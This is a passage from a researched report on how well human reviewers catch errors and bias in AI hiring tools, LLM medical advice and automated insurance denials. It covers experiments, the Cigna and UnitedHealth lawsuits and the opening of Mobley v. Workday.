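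Many employers probably don't have good records yet. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO found many employers had not completed the required data protection assessment before processing applicants' information, or had produced one that did too little to reduce the risks.

### Procedure and results

Most of these tests cover how a reviewer works, not whether the decisions improve. A recruiter could read every file, write a reason for each decision and still make hiring less fair than the software would. Ben Green, a researcher whose 2022 study Biber cites, argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies expect. A law that requires human review could then make a bad system look legitimate. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Green's proposal to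 put more of the burden on institutions, which would have to justify a system and evaluate it before using it, with democratic review. The proposal concerns government algorithms, but a law could also require employers to test a tool and its reviewers together before relying on them.

This objection is serious because, if reviewers rarely catch errors, even perfect records would only document their failure. Regulators should also want evidence about results, including selection rates from bias audits.

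But a test of procedure, unlike an audit, can settle a single case. The Amsterdam court could treat the driver who had an interview differently from the three who did not, without any statistics about other drivers. Similarly, an applicant ranked 200th could show from one log entry that nobody opened their file. To show that the ranking discriminated against a group, the applicant would need data on hundreds of other people, which the employer or vendor usually holds.

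## Experiments on people who review AI hiring recommendations

Researchers have tested whether human review changes who gets an interview by giving people hiring recommendations, some deliberately biased, and recording whom they chose. In the largest of these experiments on racial bias, most people followed the recommendations. Professionals in two other experiments departed from the recommendations much more often. In one, a discriminatory tool still influenced their choices, and in the other, they often replaced correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

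### Five résumés, four minutes

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States. (Kyra Wilson also tested embedding models with Caliskan in 2024; a different Wilson audited pymetrics.) The participants came from Prolific, where people take part in studies for pay, and were not professional recruiters. They most often reported having a small amount of experience in hiring or managing staff.

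In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The researchers chose work histories that earlier raters had scored about equally, and signalled race through names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Eight of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

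Participants first chose without any recommendations. They then completed three scenarios, in random order, with recommendations that the researchers had simulated:

- Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
- Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about as often as three real embedding models had, roughly three times in four, or favoured non-White candidates equally often.
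- Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The researchers discarded the 15% of scenarios in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, and others affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526. In all of these, the participant had picked three of the four qualified candidates, so every choice favoured one group by two to one. The table gives the estimated share of choices that included both White candidates:

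| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, people showed no clear racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices favoured the same group about as often as the AI's did. They measurably resisted the advice only when the bias was severe, and even then the great majority picked both recommended candidates.

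### What the 90% figure means

According to the paper's abstract, people favour the AI's preferred group "up to 90% of the time". This figure applies to severe bias in high-status jobs, but *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' bias on workplace questions, repeats it without that condition. For the moderate bias that Wilson and colleagues based on real models, the equivalent figures are 70% to 77%.

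If 90 of 100 participants pick two White candidates and one non-White candidate, and the other ten do the reverse, White candidates get 190 interviews and non-White candidates get 110. White candidates therefore get 63% of the interviews, not 90%. Each group has 200 candidates, so the selection rates are 95% and 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. If 75 participants picked two White candidates instead of 90, the ratio would be 0.71. Both ratios fail the four-fifths rule. The ratio couldn't have gone below 0.5 in this experiment, because anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to include at least one from each group. An employer that interviews only the recommended candidates could have a far larger gap.

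The participants also had little reason to resist the recommendations. When four candidates are about equally good, following a recommendation is a sensible way to break the tie, and someone who sees one severely biased list can't tell whether the tool always favours the same group. The experiment therefore shows how easily reviewers adopt a tool's bias when the candidates are close. It is weaker evidence of automation bias in the strict sense of following advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Reviewers might resist more when a much better candidate lacks a recommendation.

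No replication appears to have been published by late 2026. The biased advice came from a simulation, so the results don't depend on how biased current models are and only suggest what reviewers might do if a model were biased.

### Taking a test of unconscious bias first

Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, here ones linked to race and social status. Someone who is faster when White faces and high-status words share a key is said to associate the two. Employers already use such tests in bias training.

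Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first can increase the selection of candidates who don't fit a stereotype by 13%. People who took it first were more likely to prefer Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and less likely to prefer Asian candidates for low-status ones. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The researchers did not report a significant effect on how closely people followed the AI, so the test may have changed which race people associated with which job without making them more sceptical of the recommendations. People's test scores did not help predict their choices.

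Doubting the AI didn't reliably protect participants from its bias either. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that matched racial stereotypes changed choices by only about 4% on average, compared with having no advice. Severe bias that contradicted the stereotypes changed them by about 49%. These participants may have recognised familiar discrimination and missed an unfamiliar kind. This matters because many recent language models that show a racial preference favour Black names. However, the analysis was exploratory and the groups were small.

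### Professionals who had a warning and an explanation

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The applicants were real people whose performance the researchers had already measured. For the hiring test, each had added as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For the lending test, each had received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained "fair" models to predict the results without using gender or nationality, and "generic" models that used both. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

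Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Those with a model saw its overall grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to that grade. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

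The professionals followed the fair and generic models at the same low rate. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model every time.

This weak influence still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality. With the generic model, the professionals favoured men, and Italians also did worse than Germans. The professionals' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so the AI's bias added to the human bias rather than replacing it.

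Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software even when it performs better. Wilson and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The American participants chose among nearly equal applicants, while the European professionals compared applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, so they had many reasons to disagree with the model.

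A reviewer can therefore disagree with a tool often and still pass on its bias. If a tool consistently favours men and reviewers reject its recommendations for unrelated reasons, those rejections won't cancel out the bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. The interviewees saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

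### Recruiters with a good tool and a weaker one

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people pay less attention when a tool is better. The participants were 181 freelance recruiters, paid their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whether the applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a correct answer.

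Recruiters got no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right. They knew the accuracy of their tool and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback after each. The last 32 applications gave these results (the figures for recruiters with AI are estimates from a regression):

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Almost perfect AI |
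|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advice followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% accurate tool, and about as long as recruiters with no AI. Dell'Acqua describes the recruiters with the better tool as falling asleep at the wheel, but it would be just as accurate to say that the weaker tool made recruiters more attentive.

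The claim that better AI led to worse decisions has less support. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker tool had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, but that result is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a bigger problem for human review, which is that recruiters using the better tool were right only about 74% of the time, while the tool alone was right 85% of the time. Out of every 100 applications, they must have overturned at least 11 correct recommendations, plus one more for every error they fixed. Even recruiters with the almost perfect tool overruled it about 15% of the time. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better tool more warmly, so the wording may have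 affected recruiters' effort as much as the tool's accuracy did.

Collins would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one, and the figures support that for this task. Real hiring is harder to judge because recruiters usually consider more than one ability, they can sometimes get information that the tool doesn't have, and there is rarely a known correct answer to check decisions against. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that it is difficult to prove a tool has improperly influenced a reviewer, because people may disagree about what the fair outcome would have been.

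### How much review can repair

A simple model shows how often a reviewer has to depart from a biased tool to make a difference. Suppose the reviewer follows the tool with probability f. The rest of the time, the reviewer decides independently and selects people from every group at the same rate, u. If the tool selects a share t of a group, then:

final selection rate = f × t + (1 − f) × u

Say the tool selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and u is 40%. The last column assumes that the groups are the same size:

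| f | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | Decisions that differ from the tool's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 31% | 0.63 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 35% | 0.78 | 24% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | 48% |

A reviewer who judges one applicant in ten independently hardly changes the ratio. If the reviewer judges half of the applicants independently, the ratio is still just short of 0.8. It reaches 0.8 only when f is about 0.44 or lower, and at 0.44 the reviewer contradicts the tool on about 27% of applicants. The last column is lower than 1 − f because an independent reviewer agrees with the tool about half the time by chance.

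The model is based on the favorable assumption that the reviewer is unbiased. If the reviewer would independently select 44% of group A and 36% of group B, the ratio at f = 0.5 is only 0.70.

The model also shows that a better ratio doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. A reviewer who ignored half of the recommendations and selected 40% of those applicants by lottery would get the same ratio of 0.78. If the tool's scores are partly accurate, the lottery would narrow the gap by rejecting some good candidates and selecting some poor ones.

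### Applicants the reviewer never sees

The formula assumes that the reviewer considers every candidate. All three experiments above also showed participants the candidates the AI had not recommended. But many recruiters, probably including most of those who used pymetrics, see only the people the tool advanced.

In that case, the reviewer can only approve or reject people who have already got through. Each group's final rate becomes:

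final selection rate = t × (f + (1 − f) × u)

With f = 0.5 and u = 0.4, the part in brackets is 0.7. Group A's rate falls from 50% to 35% and group B's from 30% to 21%, so the ratio is still 0.60. It would be 0.60 for any other f or u too, because the reviewer reduces both rates by the same proportion.

The reviewer could raise the ratio to 0.8 by rejecting a quarter of the applicants the tool advanced from group A and none from group B. But rejecting people because they belong to group A would be disparate treatment. However careful the reviewer is, the applicants the tool wrongly rejected also stay rejected unless someone opens their files.

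*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines recruiters who could search for candidates beyond those recommended by software. It covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency and job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check this list or skip it, and could then search the database themselves. They did not see names, photos or gender.

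The researchers divided the share of women whom recruiters contacted by the share of men, so 1 means equal rates:

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top choices, if contacted automatically | 0.71 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the software's list | 0.79 |
| People whom the same recruiters found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |
| People whom recruiters found when they skipped the list | 0.81 |

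The first three rows cover vacancies where the recruiter checked the list. Choosing from the list narrowed the gap, and searching beyond it narrowed the gap further. Across all these vacancies, the ratio was 0.85.

This is more encouraging than the laboratory results, but recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies for which they checked it may have differed from the rest. The ratios also compare everyone in the database without adjusting for qualifications for a particular job, so some of the gap reflects the different occupations of men and women. The agency doesn't know who was eventually hired. Still, the gap was smallest among candidates the recruiters had searched for themselves, and someone who reads only a shortlist can't do that search.

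### Managers who overruled a useful test

Letting people overrule software more often can also make hiring worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred.

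After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information. The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers overrode the ratings. They counted one exception for every applicant a manager passed over in favor of a worse-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible.

Suppose four green, three yellow and three red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow applicant was chosen over three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring two reds would have made 14, the maximum, since each would have been chosen over seven better-rated people. The manager's exception rate is therefore 3 / 14, or 21%, close to the average of 22% in the data.

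Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate was associated with stays 6% to 7% shorter, even among managers at the same location. If these managers had mostly been spotting talent that the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed roughly 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise. The managers did not seem to be giving up long service for productivity either. In the companies that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not end up with faster workers.

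The companies did not assign managers at random. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because every green applicant had turned the job down, but the results were similar where there were enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. The jobs were simple and solitary, and a manager's judgement might be more valuable for complex work or teamwork.

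The study did not examine race or sex, so it doesn't show whether the exceptions made hiring fairer or less fair. A test that predicts who will stay could still have a disparate impact, as with the employer whose best predictor was distance from work. But the findings are strong evidence against assuming that a manager who overrules software has usually noticed a mistake.

Recruiters who work without software discriminate too. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters that found an average gap of 1.6 percentage points between White and Black names within the same employer. Kaya and Bogers cite research showing that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds receive 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters on recruitment platforms than other citizens. Asking such recruiters to correct a fairly neutral model could introduce more bias than it removes.

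### Possible remedies

**Explanations.** The European professionals saw how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, and those with the generic model, which was discriminatory, were also warned that it might discriminate. They still followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Everyone who had an AI saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations helped. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research on explanations as mixed, with explanations more useful when the task is hard. They also cite an experiment in which people relied less on biased advice once they noticed the bias, so a warning that shows reviewers the pattern in a tool's past recommendations might work better than a general one.

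The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they already viewed AI favourably. The task wasn't hiring, but the lesson applies there too. If a recruiter can accept a rejection with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, the software discourages overrides. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove that difference.

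**Deciding before seeing the advice.** None of the experiments described here had people judge a candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation for that person. Working in this order would give the employer a record of the reviewer's independent judgment and show how often the advice changed it. But someone would have to read every file, which would remove much of the time saved. An employer could use this procedure for a random sample of candidates, including some the tool rejected.

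Dell'Acqua's design, which used applications with known answers, shows how an employer could test reviewers with planted errors. The test would need to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, so that it also exposes reviewers who catch every planted error by rejecting every recommendation.

The safety report notes that automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are. But a bonus for accuracy didn't stop Dell'Acqua's recruiters from overruling correct advice, and the European professionals also missed out on money by doing this. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out, or linking pay more closely to performance. The European interviews suggest a risk in this, because a recruiter who answers only for the company's interests may have no reason to question a tool that meets the company's targets but disadvantages women.

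### When overriding helps

The number of overrides matters less than which decisions they change. Suppose the tool again advances 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, and 15 of its 70 rejections in group B are mistakes. A reviewer who corrects ten of those mistakes overrides 5% of the 200 decisions, which raises group B's rate to 40% and the impact ratio to 0.80. In the earlier table, a reviewer who also overrode 5% of decisions, but for reasons unrelated to the tool's mistakes, raised the ratio only to 0.63.

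To find those ten people, the reviewer has to see the rejected files and have information the tool lacks. A recruiter who knows that the software often misses foreign employers can check for that gap in an immigrant's application. One who rereads the same résumé and feels differently about it is more like the managers who hired reds over greens. A fault in the tool's overall pattern, such as a lower selection rate for Black applicants for one position, may not be visible in any single file, so it makes more sense to fix or withdraw the tool.

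Employers can check which kind of override their managers are making. When a manager picks someone against the tool's advice, the employer can later compare that person's work with that of similar candidates the tool preferred, as Hoffman and colleagues did with length of service. The employer should also record the race and sex of the people picked this way. If a manager's picks perform well but are nearly all White men, the manager may be spotting talent in that group and overlooking it in others.

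## Human review of AI advice in medicine and health insurance

Recruiters rarely learn whether the people they rejected would have done the job well. Doctors should be better placed to judge a machine's advice, because they examine the patient themselves and a later test or the course of the illness often shows whether the advice was right. In trials from 2025 and 2026, LLM advice improved doctors' diagnoses a lot on average, but wrong advice still misled many of them. In a much worse example of review, from health insurance, company doctors signed denials in an average of 1.2 seconds each.

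### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the most direct test, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 participants were doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. Half of the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

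Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

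The trial had no group without an LLM, so it can't show whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. Its error rate, half of the cases, was also high. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a separate trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of a model's responses and usually caught them. The Pakistani result is therefore better evidence of how a wrong answer affects a doctor than of how much harm a typical LLM does.

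### Weighing the harm against the gain

An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, measured how much an LLM helped doctors who had been trained to use one. Among the 58 doctors who finished the trial, those with an LLM and conventional resources scored 71.4%, while those with conventional resources alone scored 42.6%. Both groups took about the same time. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

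*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a net gain of 87 out of 736. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the questions twice.

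The errors here were CORA's own, and the doctors handled them imperfectly:

| First answers | Decisions | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | 171 | Switched to the right answer in 110 (64%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | 48 | Abandoned the right answer in 17 (35%) |

The net gain depended heavily on CORA being right much more often than the doctors when the two disagreed. Suppose a weaker model reversed the two counts, with 48 chances to correct a doctor and 171 chances to mislead one. If the doctors behaved the same way, they would correct about 31 wrong answers but change about 61 right ones to wrong, and their accuracy would be four points lower than when they worked alone.

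Doctors also often didn't take good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. One group worked alone and had the right diagnosis among its top three in 37.2% of cases. The other group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise. Its final answers included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. When a doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor accepted the correction in only 85 of 178 cases.

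The trial also reports that only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This is weaker evidence that doctors resist wrong suggestions than it sounds, because the 69 seem to be all the right first answers in the group, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. Fewer than 69 doctors must have had a right answer and then faced a wrong suggestion.

### Experience, warnings and citations

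Experience helps reviewers resist wrong advice, but not enough to make them reliable. The best figures come from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* The radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so this study did not test an LLM either. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, but their trial was too small to rule one out.

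None of these trials tested a warning by itself. The 20-hour course in Pakistan was far more than a warning, and doctors who had taken it still followed planted errors. Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, we can't tell whether they would have followed more errors without it.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started out right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But the pattern fits the European hiring experiment, in which explanations didn't stop a discriminatory model from influencing professionals. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's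 reasoning didn't reduce the effect of its biased answers.

The order of the work seems to matter more. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, doctors who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion became more likely to defer to it. This supports asking recruiters to judge at least a sample of applications before seeing the AI's suggestion.

A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI may have made it without seeing the AI's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors interview simulated patients. They ran the AI in every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some. One author is affiliated with the system's vendor. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in about 56% of consultations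 with visible suggestions and 39% of those with hidden ones. The difference could be due to chance. Most of the matches would probably have happened anyway, because difficult cases mislead people and software in similar ways. An employer that measures how often recruiters share a tool's errors also needs to measure how often they make the same errors when the tool's advice is hidden.

### Sound alerts that clinicians didn't follow

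Doctors in a trial know that someone is grading their diagnoses. In ordinary clinics, ignoring good advice looks like the more common failure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without an LLM that checked their records (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and are not doctors. The study enrolled 9,691 patients. Officers with the LLM wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often in both groups (2.2% with the LLM and 2.0% without).

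An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

Health workers in Nigeria were more willing to change their minds, but not much better at choosing when to do so. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), they drafted a care plan, read an LLM's feedback and could then revise the plan. A physician on site then saw the same patient. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients, but they were only slightly more likely to follow advice that matched the physician's decision than advice that didn't. Hiring managers who overrode a useful test also had trouble choosing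 when to do so.

### Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each

The insurance cases show what happens to human review when an organisation gives reviewers almost no time or freedom to disagree, though the cases did not involve LLMs.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis, and software flagged claims that didn't match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed denials of the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

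Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per file, reviewing them would have taken 20,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 60 full-time doctors for those two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, or about 2,000 a day including weekends.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to explain further. Cigna pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so a denial affects who pays, not whether the patient gets care.

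The costs explain why nobody opened the files. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. Properly reviewing and rejecting these claims would probably have cost Cigna more than paying them.

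Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge dismissed the claims for the denied benefits but let the plaintiffs rewrite them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge PXDX because Cigna said the system had not denied their insurance claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Like most job applicants, they could not tell which process had rejected them.

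By late August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties asked for more time to gather evidence. They had not finished arguing over whether the case could become a class action. No court has decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

### UnitedHealth's forecast and the 1% target

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families of two deceased members of its Medicare plans sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to override doctors and cut off care. The news site STAT had reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff with that target would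 have almost no room to disagree with the forecast, however long they spent reviewing a file. UnitedHealth says the tool is only "a guide".

The surviving claims concern only whether UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own insurance plans, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026, the court granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, as Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reported. Those documents could show how often staff departed from the forecast. The case was still at the evidence stage in September, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts.

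### Feedback, appeals and rejected cases

The conditions for catching a mistake differ a lot between these settings:

| | Hiring | LLM advice to doctors | Bulk insurance denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the right answer become known? | Rarely for people the employer rejected | Often, though sometimes late | Mainly when a patient appeals |
| Can the affected person appeal? | Only in some places | They can seek a second opinion | Yes, but few do |
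| Does the reviewer see cases the tool turned down? | Often not | Yes, the doctor sees the patient | Yes, but without opening the file |

Feedback is less useful when nobody organises it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the doctors learned each result immediately, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and thought it worked better in the first group.

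At those rates, a typical doctor would see 19 of 27 treated patients recover in the first group and 12 of 17 in the second. The recovery rate is about 70% in both groups, but a doctor who remembers only the recoveries will think the labels are right. The experiment was artificial, and doctors who knew nothing else about the drug had some reason to trust the labels. Recruiters face a harder version of this problem because they see no results for the people they turned away.

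An appeal can correct an individual mistake and let the organisation learn that it made one. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, lost an internal appeal after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, and Rogin reported for PBS that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials by insurers in 2021. An organisation that takes the lack of an appeal as agreement will conclude that its tool is almost always right.

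Cigna's doctors had one advantage over recruiters who see only a shortlist, because the system sent them the cases it had rejected. They could have reversed any of those rejections, but they would have had to open the patient's file.

The hiring findings about accuracy apply well to medicine. Doctors, like recruiters, often overrule advice that is better than their own judgement, and doctor and tool together frequently do worse than the tool alone. Hiring reviewers also deferred almost completely to severely biased recommendations, but that finding applies less well. When CORA contradicted a correct answer, its users kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, probably because a medical question gives doctors something to check the advice against, which a choice among four equally good résumés does not. These trials didn't test whether doctors would pass on a model's racial bias.

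Insurers could find out how often their tools are wrong more easily than employers can. If an insurer sent 400 randomly chosen denials to independent doctors and they overturned 20%, the rate for all denials would probably be between 16% and 24%. An employer could have people reread 400 rejected applications, but that would only give a second opinion about who might do the job well, and the employer could check that opinion only by hiring some of the rejected applicants.

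## Mobley v. Workday: a hiring tool examined in court

Rejected job applicants, like the patients who sued Cigna, may have to go to court to learn how an organisation turned them down. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's hiring software disproportionately harms people who are Black, female, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this. The case began in February 2023, and no court has found the software discriminatory. The rulings so far mostly concern who can sue, under which laws and with what evidence. They matter beyond this case because Workday's main defence is that its customers' staff make the decisions.

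### How one applicant's rejections became a case against a vendor

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, mentions rejection emails that arrived outside business hours and within an hour of an application. His résumé listed Morehouse College, which his lawyers argue could have indicated his race, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

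In January 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint, partly because it didn't show why laws written for employers should apply to a software company. Mobley amended the complaint, and in July 2024 Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and had discriminated intentionally, but she let him argue that Workday was its customers' agent.

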